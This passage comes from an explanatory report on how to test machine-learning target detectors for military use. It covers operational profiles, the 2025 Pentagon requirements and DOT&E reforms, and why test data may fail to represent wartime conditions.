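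This kind of change happened to the mine-resistant trucks known as MRAPs. The United States bought thousands of them for Iraq, where they drove mainly on roads. On Afghanistan's narrow mountain tracks, the tall, heavy trucks got stuck or rolled over. In 2009 the Pentagon ordered a smaller model with better off-road suspension, the M-ATV, for Afghanistan.

### Who sets and checks the profile now

For two decades, the services wrote their requirements under the Joint Capabilities Integration and Development System (JCIDS), which called for documents such as the Operational Mode Summary/Mission Profile. A council of senior officers, the Joint Requirements Oversight Council, reviewed and approved the results. In August 2025, the Pentagon announced the end of JCIDS, aiming to field new technology faster. On 7 November, Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg told the Joint Staff to start dismantling the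 system and to withdraw its manuals within 120 days, in *Reforming the Joint Requirements Process to Accelerate Fielding of Warfighting Capabilities* (2025), issued by the Office of the Secretary of War (the Department of Defense is now also called the Department of War). The council now ranks the most pressing problems facing the joint force, and each service decides its own requirements unless the law requires otherwise.

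The U.S. Air Force's *Interim Air Force Guidance for Requirements Process* (2026), issued in July, cites the manual for the successor, the Joint Force Requirements Process, dated 15 January 2026. The November memorandum does not mention the OMS/MP. In practice, the services will decide the OMS/MP's future, as they were ordered to review their own processes and cut paperwork of little value. A service could decide that a detailed usage forecast has little value, but it would still need one to test reliability, because a requirement such as a 75% chance of completing an 18-hour mission already contains part of a profile. The Department's manual on the operational testing of AI-enabled systems, DoDM 5000.101, is separate from the joint requirements process.

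The reform could improve the profiles. An OMS/MP written ten years before a system reaches the troops is a long-range forecast. The memorandum encourages services to buy products and experiment with them before settling their requirements, which would let them watch how soldiers use the equipment. The risk is that nobody outside the service checks the forecast. Combatant commanders, the officers who run operations in each region, are the people most likely to know whether a profile fits their theatre. But in Breaking Defense's *Pentagon terminating JCIDS process as part of larger acquisition reform memo* (2025), one expert, Greenwalt, said it was unclear how the Pentagon's new experimentation body would take account of their needs.

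DOT&E, the office that checks the realism of operational tests, has shrunk. On 27 May 2025 Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth ordered it to cut its staff, arguing that an internal review had found redundant and non-essential work that slowed the delivery of weapons. He put the saving at more than $300 million a year. According to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026), the office went from 126 civilian posts, 106 of them filled, to 30. GAO's breakdown by division adds up to only 89 posts before the cuts, 30 in June 2025 and 45 by January 2026. The land warfare division, which covers vehicles like the JLTV, fell from 19 posts to 4 and had regained one.

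GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (30 June 2026) found that the changes had streamlined some of the office's work but reduced its capacity to oversee testing. Staff told GAO that they had more programmes than before, some in unfamiliar fields, and that weapons were now more likely to reach troops with undocumented shortfalls. These are the views of people whose own office had lost most of its posts, and they describe a risk rather than an observed failure. It is easier to verify that the Pentagon stopped the work of the Institute for Defense Analyses, the contractor that managed the office's test data, and that staff lost access to the data for about two months.

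The number of programmes the office oversaw fell from 265 in 2024 to 173 in 2025. The cuts do not explain all of the drop, since some programmes had ended or merged. GAO's interviewees also worried that the services could avoid operational tests by using the "middle tier" of acquisition, a fast route for prototypes and early fielding. By February 2026 the office was overseeing 15 of roughly 110 such efforts, according to a letter to Hegseth released by the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026).

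On 30 July 2026 the office also removed the links to 25 years of its annual reports from its public website. A defence official told Responsible Statecraft (*Why would the Pentagon want to hide weapons testing results?*) that the reports had moved to a secure site for authorised personnel. The Department's reason was that adversaries could use AI to combine unclassified details into "highly detailed vulnerability profiles". The worry is plausible because the reports list weapons' faults, but the watchdog group POGO found on 17 August that anyone who knew the old files' addresses could still open them on the same website. POGO also argued that the removal appears to break the law, since one statute requires an unclassified annual report and another requires the Pentagon to post its reports to Congress online.

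Warren and Representative Donald Norcross asked Hegseth to restore the reports and to answer their questions by 26 August. Outsiders could read in the annual reports that the JLTV's first user test ran in 96-hour scenarios in Georgia, or that its production test covered 36,000 miles. Without such details, a reader who sees that a weapon passed its operational test cannot compare the test conditions with those of a war.

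## From a mission profile to the inputs of a learned component

An OMS/MP might state that a reconnaissance drone will spend 90% of its flying hours over open country and 10% over towns, but the vehicle detector on board receives only images. To work out how often each kind of image will arrive, someone has to trace the mission down to the detector's input, and each step involves choices that the OMS/MP does not record.

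### How a mission turns into images

For a detector on a drone, the steps are roughly these:

1. The mission determines what the crew looks for and when. A drone that watches a supply road at night will mostly see trucks in the dark.
2. The search area determines the background and the civilian traffic.
3. The sensor, its distance and its angle determine how large a vehicle appears and which side of it shows.
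4. An earlier stage, such as a motion tracker, a simple screening program or a person steering the camera, picks out places that deserve a closer look.
5. The software cuts a small image, or crop, around each of these places and passes it to the detector.

The third step alone can determine the result. *ATR Performance Modeling and Estimation* (Dudgeon, 1998) surveyed automatic target recognition (ATR), which is software that finds and names targets in sensor data. It put the minimum at roughly 50 to 100 pixels on the target, even for easy problems. The hull of a T-72 covers about 25 square metres, so it fills about 270 pixels if each pixel is a foot across, but only 25 if each is a metre across.

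The screening stage also changes the mix of images. *The Adaptive SAR ATR problem set (AdaptSAPS)*, by Wise, Fitzgerald and Ross, describes this stage for synthetic aperture radar (SAR), which builds a picture of the ground from echoes collected along an aircraft's path. One scene may cover a square kilometre or more, and the screening program cuts out crops of a few hundred square metres. In 100 scenes of background, it found 1,160 places that looked like targets. Small buildings, vehicles and other isolated man-made objects accounted for 345 of these crops, and grass and forest canopy for only 120. The next component therefore receives images of isolated man-made objects far more often than their share of the land area would suggest.

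For the same reason, a terrain's share of flying time can differ from its share of demands. Suppose the drone's screening program passes the detector 20 image crops an hour over open country and 200 an hour over towns. An average flying hour then yields 0.9 × 20 = 18 crops from open country and 0.1 × 200 = 20 from towns, so towns account for 10% of the hours in the OMS/MP but 53% of the detector's demands.

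Operators also shape the profile. A crew that has learned not to trust the detector at long range may fly closer, which gives the detector easier images. A crew that trusts its own eyes by day may switch the detector on only at night, when the images are harder.

The component can also change its own inputs. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) studies an underwater vehicle that inspects pipes and cables. Its detector feeds the software that avoids obstacles and plans the route, and the paper's hazard analysis found that a wrong label can lead to erratic navigation. Once the vehicle leaves its planned path, its camera gives the detector images that it would not otherwise have received.

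Nobody can write all this down in advance, pixel by pixel. It is more practical to run the whole system through missions drawn from the OMS/MP and record the inputs that reach the component. Dong and colleagues did this in a simulated water tank, with random disturbances so that no two missions produced the same images. The recorded profile is only as realistic as the missions, the scenery and the behaviour of the people in the trial.

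### What counts as one demand

How good a detector looks can depend on whether the tester counts frames, vehicles or hours. A false alarm on one frame in 10,000 seems excellent, but at 30 frames a second it means about 11 false alarms an hour.

Suppose each vehicle stays in view for 50 frames and the detector misses it in 20% of all frames. If the misses are random, practically every vehicle is detected in at least one frame. If the misses are all of the same well-camouflaged vehicles, the detector never finds one vehicle in five. The failure probability per frame is 20% in both cases, so a commander who wants to know how many vehicles will go undetected should ask for the failure probability per vehicle.

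Grouped failures also make a test smaller than it looks, as with the 3,316 frames that came from only 80 videos. Frames from one flight share the weather, the light and often the same few vehicles, but they need not all pass or fail together. For such in-between cases, survey statisticians, who have the same problem when they interview several people from one household, use this approximation:

effective number = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

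Here n is the number of frames, m is the number from each flight, and ρ is the correlation between the results of two frames from the same flight (0 if they are unrelated, 1 if they always pass or fail together). For 1,000 frames it gives:

| Flights | Frames from each | Effective number if ρ = 0.1 | Effective number if ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 10 | 2 |
| 20 | 50 | 169 | 39 |
| 200 | 5 | 714 | 333 |
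| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

With a single flight, the effective number of demands can never exceed 1/ρ, however long the drone stays up. If 1,000 frames pass without a failure and are treated as independent, the formula for a clean run gives a 95% upper bound of 0.3% on the failure rate. With 10 effective demands, the bound is about 26%. The second figure is rough because the approximation describes the spread of an estimated failure rate and was not made for clean runs, but the difference is too large to ignore.

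Estimating ρ requires comparing different flights, so testers need to record which flight each image came from. Similarly, Zhao asks that test results for language models record which answers came from the same conversation or user.

### Target, sensor and environment

Specialists in target recognition use the term "operating conditions" for the circumstances that affect performance, and they sort them into three groups. Target conditions include a vehicle's type and version, its fittings and its turret position. Sensor conditions include the viewing angle and noise. Environmental conditions include the ground, the season and nearby objects.

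Each added difference in a vehicle's configuration multiplies the number of groups. Dudgeon lists hatches, doors, toolboxes, fuel drums, cables, shovels, canvas covers and camouflage nets as things that alter a vehicle's appearance on radar. Ten yes-or-no differences give 1,024 versions of one tank, not counting turret angle.

The best-known attempt to test such conditions is the Moving and Stationary Target Acquisition and Recognition programme (MSTAR), run by the Pentagon's research agency DARPA and the Air Force Research Laboratory. It recorded radar images near Huntsville, Alabama, in September 1995 and at Eglin Air Force Base, Florida, in November 1996. Researchers still test on the public part of the data, under two kinds of conditions.

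Under the standard operating condition, a recogniser learns from images taken at a depression angle of 17° (the angle at which the radar looks down from the horizontal) and is tested on images taken at 15°. *Background Debiased SAR Target Recognition via Causal Interventional Regularizer* (2023) adds that the test vehicles have the same serial numbers and fittings as those used in training, so they are the same individual vehicles. Dudgeon notes that a few degrees considerably alter the grain of a radar image, but the two-degree change leaves the shape almost untouched. Modern networks score about 99% on this test.

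The extended operating conditions depart further from the training data. Keydel, Lee and Moore (1996), in *MSTAR extended operating conditions*, list changes of viewing angle, moved parts such as turrets, different fittings, partly hidden vehicles and variants within one type. The programme designed these conditions to reflect real battlefields. They also warn that a recogniser that works from measured examples is limited to the situations in its reference data. They were arguing for a rival approach that predicts a target's appearance from a model of it, but the warning applies equally to today's learned components.

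"Extended conditions" can refer to different tests. *Automatic Target Recognition on Synthetic Aperture Radar Imagery* (2020), a survey of the field, found that researchers had invented further standard and extended setups over the years, which prevents direct comparison between methods. Readers therefore need to know which extended conditions a recogniser passed under.

The public images are also less varied than their number suggests. Wise and colleagues count 17,096 target images of only 23 individual objects. All 429 images of the BTR-70 armoured carrier show the same vehicle, so they provide only one example from which to generalise to other BTR-70s. Only four vehicles and a metal test shape appear at the steeper angles of 30° and 45°.

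Radar images of a vehicle taken from neighbouring directions are nearly identical, so dividing them at random puts near-copies in both the training and test sets. *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (Shaya, 2026) avoids random splits for this reason. The standard test in *ATRNet-STAR* (2025), a much larger set of radar images of civilian vehicles, does divide them at random, with 70% for training and 30% for testing. By Shaya's reasoning, a good score on that test partly reflects memorisation of the training images.

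The word "standard" can mislead a military reader, because it refers to the easiest case in the laboratory rather than the most common case in war. The labels are based on how much the test images differ from the training images, and do not indicate how often a condition will occur.

### Conditions without frequencies

Makers of automated cars specify an operational design domain, a list of the conditions in which the car is meant to work, such as dry motorways by day below a certain speed. Aviation regulators have adopted the term for learned components in aircraft. The domain for a drone's detector might cover day and night, dry weather and rain, altitudes of 500 to 3,000 metres, and any terrain except snow.

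The list is useful because a crew can check it before take-off, but unlike an operational profile, it does not give the probability of each condition, and the failure probability depends on those probabilities. Zhao writes that assessing an autonomous vehicle takes probabilities within the domain, "not merely a list of possible scenarios". Suppose the detector fails on 3% of images in dry weather and 15% in rain. Its failure probability is 3.6% for a unit that sees rain 5% of the time and 9% for one that sees rain half of the time, although both units stay inside the domain on every flight.

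### How many of the objects are military

A detector can become much less useful when military vehicles make up a smaller share of the objects it scans, even if its published detection and false-alarm rates still hold. Suppose a detector raises an alarm on 90% of military vehicles and on 5% of all other objects. On a test range where half of 1,000 objects are military vehicles, it raises 450 correct alarms and 25 false ones, so 95% of its alarms are correct. Over a town where 20 of 1,000 objects are military vehicles, it raises 18 correct alarms and 49 false ones, so only 27% are correct.

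The Air Force Research Laboratory built this kind of variation into AdaptSAPS. Its ten ready-made "missions" each specify the proportions of targets, confusing objects and plain background, and the recogniser is not supposed to know them. The target-rich mission has 60% targets and the target-poor one 30%. Applying the same 90% and 5% to these shares gives:

| Share of objects that are military | Alarms per 1,000 objects | Share of alarms that are correct | Share of objects on which the detector errs |
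|---|---|---|---|
| 60% (AdaptSAPS, target-rich) | 560 | 96% | 8.0% |
| 50% | 475 | 95% | 7.5% |
| 30% (AdaptSAPS, target-poor) | 305 | 89% | 6.5% |
| 2% | 67 | 27% | 5.1% |

As military vehicles become rarer, one of the two right-hand columns improves and the other gets worse. The detector errs on a smaller share of objects, because most are now civilian and it is better at those, but most of its alarms become false. The two measures differ in what they count as a demand. If each object is a demand, the probability of failure falls from 7.5% on the test range to 5.1% over the town. An operator has to act on alarms, and if each alarm is a demand, the probability of failure rises from 5% to 73%.

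Even AdaptSAPS's target-poor mission has far more targets than a drone would meet over most inhabited places. That is reasonable for a set of research problems, since a mission of 120 images with 2% targets would contain only two or three. But the share of correct alarms in such a test is weak evidence of what the share would be over a town.

The 5% false alarm rate is an average over different kinds of civilian objects. If the detector raises an alarm on 4% of cars and 24% of farm machines, its false alarm rate is 5% where one civilian object in 20 is a farm machine. At harvest time, when farm machines make up 30% of civilian objects, the rate doubles to 10%. Over the town with 2% military vehicles, only 16% of the alarms are then correct.

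### Estimating a profile over images

Naming a handful of conditions leaves a great deal of variation inside each of them. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*, tried to build a profile directly over the inputs. The work came from the University of Liverpool, Heriot-Watt University and the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), part of Britain's Ministry of Defence. It divides the space of possible inputs into small cells and computes

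p = Σ wᵢ · pᵢ

where wᵢ is the probability that the next input falls in cell i, and pᵢ is the chance that the classifier gets a random input from that cell wrong. This is the earlier sum over demands, with cells in place of single demands.

The method needs a correct answer for each cell. Inputs from different classes usually lie some minimum distance apart, so if the cells are smaller than that distance, every input in a cell should have the same correct answer. The researchers take that answer from the labelled data in the cell. They estimate pᵢ by testing the classifier on many random inputs inside the cell, which measures robustness, meaning whether the classifier's answer stays the same when the input changes slightly. They estimate wᵢ by placing a small smooth hump on every data point and adding the humps up, so cells in regions with more data get more weight.

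The main demonstration used inputs of only two numbers each, which gave 250 × 250 cells. Other tests used two invented data sets of the same kind and two collections of small pictures, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (animals and vehicles).

| Data | Error on the ordinary test set | Error averaged over cells, equal weights | Error weighted by the estimated profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-number inputs, main example | 1.8% | 0.30% | 0.49% |
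| Two-number inputs, sparse data | 8.0% | 0.80% | 0.83% |
| Two-number inputs, dense data | 0.8% | 0.47% | 0.52% |
| MNIST digits | 2.4% | 10.7% | 3.7% |
| CIFAR-10 pictures | 8.5% | 23.8% | 23.4% |

In the main example, the classifier made its mistakes near the border between the two classes, where data points were common, so weighting raised the estimate. For the digits, weighting cut it to a third. The size and direction of the correction therefore depend on whether the classifier makes its mistakes where data points are common or rare.

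The paper gives an upper 97.5% confidence bound of 0.49% for the main example, almost the same as the estimate. Its formula adds 1.96 times the square root of the variance, which gives about 0.9% with the listed variance. The published bound appears to use the listed figure without taking the root, so either the column holds standard deviations or the bound is too low. The formula also assumes that the cells' estimates are independent, but each hump in the main example spreads over dozens of neighbouring cells, so their weights must rise and fall together.

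Large images are harder to handle, because the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of pixels. Dividing each dimension into ten gives 100 cells for an input of two numbers and 10⁷⁸⁴ for a 28-by-28-pixel image of a digit. Zhao and colleagues therefore compressed each picture to 8 or 16 numbers, ranked the cells by weight and tested only the top 170,000 for the digits and the top 23,000 for CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 tests took about 43 hours of computing, at 6.74 seconds a cell. They gave no confidence bound for either dataset.

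One suggestion is to test enough cells to cover, say, 99% of the profile and assume the component always fails in the rest. The untested 1% then adds a percentage point to the estimated failure probability, so 99% coverage could never support a claim of 1 failure in 1,000.

For a war, the harder problem is obtaining the weights. The method assumes that the data set is a random sample from the operational profile, and Zhao and colleagues concede that this may fail because developers usually collect balanced data. The method gives almost no weight to kinds of images that nobody has collected. If a cell contains no labelled data, it treats the classifier's majority answer there as correct. If a detector mistook every snow-covered tank for a rock, and nobody had collected such images, the method would therefore treat the detector's answers as correct and give those cells almost no weight.

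Dong and colleagues, who include most of the same researchers, replaced the top-ranked cells with a random sample, which allows a confidence bound for image inputs. They applied this method to the underwater vehicle, whose 256 × 256 colour images they compressed to eight numbers, and to a real ground robot that recognises traffic signs. They drew the sample from cells around images already collected. The bound covers only the uncertainty from sampling the cells and takes the estimated profile as exact.

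### The same sum for language models

In the 2026 article on language models, Zhao applies the argument to software that answers questions in ordinary prose. The example is OpenAI's GPT-4o, which scored 90.9% on one reading test and 55.2% on another. The scores come from *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025), which also tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The first test asks yes-or-no questions about short passages, and the second sets multiple-choice reading questions at high-school level. The researchers then varied the assumed share of high-school questions. Weighting the raw scores by these shares gives:

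| Share of high-school questions | GPT-4o, wrong answers | Claude Sonnet 4.5, wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 13% | 11% |
| 51.7% | 28% | 13% |
| 90% | 41% | 15% |

The assumed mix determines GPT-4o's result but hardly affects Claude's, whose two scores were 90% and 84%. None of the mixes describes real users. The middle one weights the two data sets by size, as benchmark averages usually do.

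Zhao adds that two people can word the same question differently and get answers of different quality, so a language model's profile, like a detector's, also has to describe how inputs vary within each kind of demand.

### An invented detector with two profiles

The calculations in later sections need a case with round numbers. The following detector is invented, and so are its test and its war. Its developers tested it on 3,000 images, one demand each, and the war then brought a different mix:

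| Operating condition | Test images | Share of test | Share in the war | Images of this kind per 3,000 in the war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear day | 1,500 | 50% | 30% | 900 |
| Night | 750 | 25% | 25% | 750 |
| Desert | 450 | 15% | 5% | 150 |
| Urban | 270 | 9% | 20% | 600 |
| Snow | 30 | 1% | 20% | 600 |

A real image can fit more than one row, as a snowy town at night fits three. The example therefore puts any image with snow under snow, any other night image under night, and each remaining image under the first of urban, desert or clear day that fits. It also treats the 3,000 images as independent, although 30 snow images from one flight would be equivalent to about eight independent ones if ρ were 0.1.

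The developers' test covered all five conditions that the war would bring, so an operational design domain based on that test would have listed them all. But if the detector had failed on every snow image, its failure rate would have risen by at most one percentage point in the test and by up to 20 percentage points in the war.

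## What it means for test data to represent war

The developers of the invented detector could fairly call their 3,000 test images representative, because the images included every condition that the war would bring. A critic could just as fairly call them unrepresentative, because snow made up 1% of the test and 20% of the war. In military testing, the word has at least four meanings:

- Proportion: the conditions occur in the test as often as they do in use.
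- Coverage: every condition of interest occurs in the test, however rare it is.
- Realism: each condition in the test resembles the real thing.
- Difficulty: the test includes the hardest conditions that the system could plausibly meet.

To measure a failure rate in use, a test needs realistic inputs in the same proportions as in use. Broad coverage and difficult inputs mostly help testers find weaknesses before an enemy does.

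### A test of 100 images

Suppose testers somehow know the mix of conditions in the coming war and collect 100 images to match it: 30 of clear days, 25 of night, 5 of desert, 20 of towns and 20 of snow. They have no photographs of vehicles in snow, so they use software to whiten the ground in summer photographs. The test covers all five conditions in the right proportions. But real snow also settles on hulls and reflects light upwards, and the edited pictures show neither effect.

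Suppose the detector fails on 5% of images without snow, 10% of the edited snow images, 30% of real snow images with a vehicle in the open, and 80% of those with a vehicle under a white camouflage net. In the war, a tenth of the snow images show a vehicle under a net. Different versions of the test would then give these failure rates on average:

| Test | Images | Failure rate | Main defect |
|---|---|---|---|
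| Snow images edited from summer photographs | 100 | 6% | Unrealistic snow |
| Real snow, vehicles in the open | 100 | 10% | No vehicles under nets |
| The same, plus 40 images of vehicles under nets in snow | 140 | 30% | Far too much snow |
| The war itself | | 11% | |

Developers would learn the most from the test with the 40 extra images, but it gives by far the worst estimate of the failure rate because vehicles under nets make up 29% of its images and only 2% of wartime inputs.

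Proportion does not guarantee coverage either, since a random sample can easily miss a rare condition, like the hardware recovery in Fone Follower's profile.

Developers of electronic warfare systems, some of which now use machine learning to recognise and counter enemy signals, face this trade-off. The Acquisition Innovation Research Center's *Digital Transformation in Test and Evaluation for AI/ML, Autonomous, and Evolving Systems* (2024), a report by Pentagon-funded university researchers, found that some developers did not trust the military's test facilities to reproduce a realistic environment. The signals there need to be denser, more varied and quicker to react to the system under test. All three programmes that the researchers spoke to had moved to flight tests or were doing so. The researchers judged flight tests representative enough but less rigorous than facility tests can be.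 However, a typical facility test lasts a few weeks and allows only a couple of thousand runs.

### What the official texts ask for

The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101*, which took effect on 9 December 2024, sets procedures for operational testing of AI-enabled systems. It mainly covers components that learn from labelled examples, such as vehicle detectors, and excludes generative AI. The manual requires testers to keep an independent test dataset that the developers never see. This dataset must be "operationally representative", use existing scenarios such as those for defence planning, and allow for spurious or erroneous inputs. It must also contain out-of-distribution samples (examples unlike the training data) to test whether the system works as conditions change.

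"Operationally representative" could refer to proportion, coverage or realism. The out-of-distribution samples provide coverage and difficulty. Testers can put both kinds of data in one dataset, but they should not average the results across them, because the manual does not set a share for out-of-distribution samples and the average would depend on how many the testers included.

The manual also tells test agencies to define what counts as an adequate test, and suggests two kinds of metric. One measures how similar the test data are to the training data. The other checks whether the test data contain the combinations of features found in the operational environment, and how closely the dataset represents the "actual operational environment". Nobody can observe that environment before a war, so testers can only compare their data with a planning scenario, which, like the OMS/MP, is a forecast.

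In its February 2025 guidebook on developmental testing, the Department of Defense asks reviewers to check whether the data fully cover the intended mission space, whether they are statistically representative with respect to relevant labels or events, and whether any synthetic data are operationally equivalent to real data. These checks correspond to coverage, proportion and realism. A very large dataset can satisfy all three, but when some conditions are rare, a small one usually falls short on either proportion or coverage.

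The guidebook also calls for data that match the frequency and "co-occurrence" of situations, which is a stricter requirement than matching each frequency separately. A test could have the right shares of snow images and night images but no images of snow at night, even if half of the snow images in the war were taken in the dark.

The guidebook suggests checking synthetic data, such as the edited snow images, with principal components analysis, which finds the directions in which a dataset varies most. If the synthetic images vary in very different ways than the real ones do, the method that generated them may be flawed. The check is useful but incomplete because, as the guidebook acknowledges, developers typically don't know in advance which relationships in the data a model will rely on.

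Some of the recommended checks compare data only with other data from the same collection. For example, the guidebook advises developers to verify that their training and test images are statistically similar. This catches a careless split, but if nobody photographed vehicles in snow, neither set will contain such images and the two can still pass the check.

When the guidebook came out, the Department required programmes to verify, validate and accredit their data but had issued no official guidance on how to comply. Accreditation is approval for a specific use, so a dataset accredited for one mission would need another review before a programme used it for a different one.

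The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (September 2025) covers systems that act physically without continuous human control. This includes a detector that steers an autonomous drone, but not one that only advises a crew. The guidebook, which is "not a directive", says that data problems "abound", including in realism, availability and adequacy.

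European aviation rules separate two of the meanings more clearly. *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (2026) applies a method of compliance from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which treats representativeness and completeness as two separate demonstrations. Using simulated near-collisions between aircraft, the researchers first check how the data are distributed over the system's declared operating domain and look for thin regions, then check whether the data are complete. The order matters because filling a thin region adds data and changes the mix of combinations, which would invalidate an earlier completeness check. However, adding an example to supply a missing combination also shifts the proportions.

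### Measuring the gap between test and field

Statisticians use a two-sample test to judge whether two collections could have come from the same distribution. For test images and field images, it might work like this:

1. Choose a number that summarises the gap between the collections, such as the difference in average brightness, and calculate it.
2. Mix all the images together and divide them at random into two piles of the original sizes.
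3. Calculate the gap between the piles, and repeat the shuffle 1,000 times or so.
4. If the real gap is larger than 95% of the shuffled ones, conclude that the collections probably differ.

A statistical test on a small sample often misses a difference between test and field data. If 20% of field images show snow, ten independent field images still have an 11% chance of containing none. With a large enough sample, the test will detect differences that do not matter, because almost any two real collections differ in some way.

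Brightness is a crude summary, so researchers sometimes train a classifier to tell the two collections apart, then test it on images held back from training. If it correctly sorts at least 113 of 200 images, half from each collection, it has beaten the score that guessing would produce in 19 attempts out of 20. The classifier can pick up patterns that nobody thought to measure, but it may also pick up irrelevant ones. If the field cameras print the time in a corner of each picture, the classifier can score 100% by detecting the timestamp, even if the timestamp has no effect on the vehicle detector.

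Neither method tells testers which conditions are missing. Combinatorial coverage, which software engineers developed for choosing test cases, gives them a list. Kuhn, Raunak and Kacker (2021), in *Combinatorial Coverage Difference Measurement*, a draft paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, explain it with four test cases and four yes-or-no factors. With military labels in place of their letters, the cases would be:

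| Image | Night | Snow | Town | Camouflage net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | No | No | No |
| 2 | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| 3 | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| 4 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Four factors with two values each make six pairs, and each pair has four combinations of values, so there are 24 combinations. These images contain 19 of them, or 79%. Both values of every factor occur somewhere, but no image shows snow at night, a town at night, a town without snow, snow outside a town, or a night scene without a net.

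The argument for counting pairs of parameter values comes from studies of ordinary software, where one or two parameters caused most failures. Machine learning components may not follow the same pattern.

### Aircraft in California and rotated digits

Lanus, Freeman and colleagues (2021) adapted this count to compare two datasets. Their measure, set difference combinatorial coverage, is the share of combinations in one dataset that never occur in the other:

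difference = combinations in B that are missing from A / all combinations in B

A and B are not interchangeable. If A is the training data and B the field data, the result is the share of combinations in the field data that are absent from the training data.

They tried it on satellite images from Southern and Northern California, some of which contained aircraft. Kuhn, one of the researchers, says in the talk *Assured Autonomy* that the team described each image by 12 features, each divided into three equal ranges, which makes 594 possible pairs of values.

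| Training images | Images in use | Combinations in use that were missing from training | Performance in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Southern California (21,151) | Northern California (10,849) | 12% | Dropped |
| Northern California (10,849) | Southern California (21,151) | 2% | Did not drop |

The model trained on half as many images transferred better, which puzzled the researchers until they counted the combinations. A military buyer could do the same count to question a supplier who advertises a very large training set. But the experiment covers only one pair of regions.

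Cody, Lanus and colleagues (2022), in *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, ran a fuller experiment with handwritten digits. They trained a classifier on 9,000 upright digits and tested it on digits turned by up to 90 degrees:

| Rotation | Accuracy | Training combinations missing from the rotated images | Combinations in the rotated images missing from training |
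|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 99% | 0% | 0% |
| 15° | 95% | 4% | 7% |
| 30° | 75% | 6% | 5% |
| 45° | 44% | 9% | 10% |
| 60° | 27% | 15% | 7% |
| 75° | 20% | 25% | 7% |
| 90° | 17% | 28% | 9% |

The researchers offer this as evidence against critics who had argued that coverage is unrelated to error on natural inputs. The two are related, but not in the way the aircraft experiment would lead a tester to expect. In California, the warning sign was the share of combinations that were new to the model. For the digits, that share stayed between 5% and 10% while accuracy fell from 95% to 17%, and the share of training combinations that had disappeared from the new images rose instead. Before a war, a tester would not know which of the two shares to watch.

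The result also depended on which factors the researchers recorded. Three were the digit itself, whether it contains a closed loop, and how dense the image is, and rotating a digit hardly changes any of these. The fourth was the image's position on a map produced by another neural network, which compresses images into a few numbers. When the researchers left the fourth out, the relation between coverage and error disappeared. Similarly, if testers of a vehicle detector record only terrain, season and time of day, their measured coverage will not fall when the enemy starts welding metal cages over its tanks.

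Testers must also divide each factor into ranges. If a drone flies at 500 to 3,000 metres and the testers split its altitude into three equal ranges, the lowest runs from 500 to about 1,330 metres. A vehicle directly below fills nearly seven times as many pixels at 500 metres as at 1,300, but the testers would count both altitudes as the same condition.

The Acquisition Innovation Research Center team turned these metrics into a software tool called CODEX, which grew out of research code for Project Maven, the Pentagon's programme for analysing drone footage with AI. In the team's trials, performance varied more on test samples whose combinations of factors were missing from the training data. The team acknowledges that it is often unclear how to divide factors into ranges, and how the frequency of a combination relates to the model's performance on it.

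### Similar inputs, different errors

Even a perfect match on the recorded factors does little to predict errors. When the digits were rotated 90 degrees, 6,848 of the 10,000 contained only combinations that had occurred in training, but the classifier got only 21% of those 6,848 right.

*Empirically Measuring Transfer Distance for System Design and Operation* (Cody, Adams and Beling, 2021) found something similar with overhead images from southern and northern California. A classifier trained to detect aircraft in the southern images was nearly 98% accurate on other southern images and nearly 85% accurate on northern ones. The paper also measured the distance between sets of images by compressing them with a neural network and comparing their distributions using a standard statistic, the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Two samples from the south were 5.60 apart on average, and a southern and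 a northern sample were 5.97 apart.

Errors rose about sevenfold while the distance rose by 7%, from 5.60 to 5.97. The researchers wrote that this small difference in distance corresponded to a "slight drop" in accuracy, and suggested that commanders could use such distances in deciding whether to deploy a system. Elsewhere in the paper, they say that in defence the difference between a 2% and a 15% error rate counts as failure. A commander who saw only the two distances would have had no reason to cancel the mission.

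Misclassified images tended to lie further from the training data. Northern images of aircraft were 0.94 away from the southern ones when classified correctly and 1.99 away when misclassified. For images without aircraft, the figures were 2.34 and 3.11. No single cut-off separates correct from incorrect classifications, because correctly classified images without aircraft lay further away than misclassified images of aircraft. Sorting the images into these groups also required knowing the correct answers.

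The same paper describes a classifier that diagnosed faults in a hydraulic actuator, a device that moves machinery by fluid pressure, with 98% accuracy. After engineers took the actuator apart and rebuilt it, the classifier did barely better than guessing. Sensor readings from the healthy machine looked much the same before and after the rebuild, but readings from the damaged machine did not. Cody and colleagues note that engineers can often compare only healthy data, because they have few recorded failures. An army that compares training images with pictures from peacetime patrols is in a similar position. The training images may closely match the patrol pictures, but they would not match pictures of vehicles under fire.

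The right answer can also change while the image stays the same. Both Russia and Ukraine use the T-72, so if a component labels vehicles as friendly or hostile, the two armies need opposite labels for the same photograph of one. Comparing the images alone will not show this difference.

Every measure of closeness also needs field data. For the actuator, the distance estimates stabilized only after at least 300 to 350 samples from the rebuilt machine. The researchers point out that collecting military images may require flying through hostile airspace, that battlefields seldom allow enough collection, and that an adversary can change how its vehicles look. In peacetime, testers can use data from exercises, other countries' wars and captured equipment, but a small distance to any of these is evidence that the test data resemble that source, not that they resemble the next war. The measures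 become more useful once a system is in the field and images arrive from the war itself.

### Coverage or proportion

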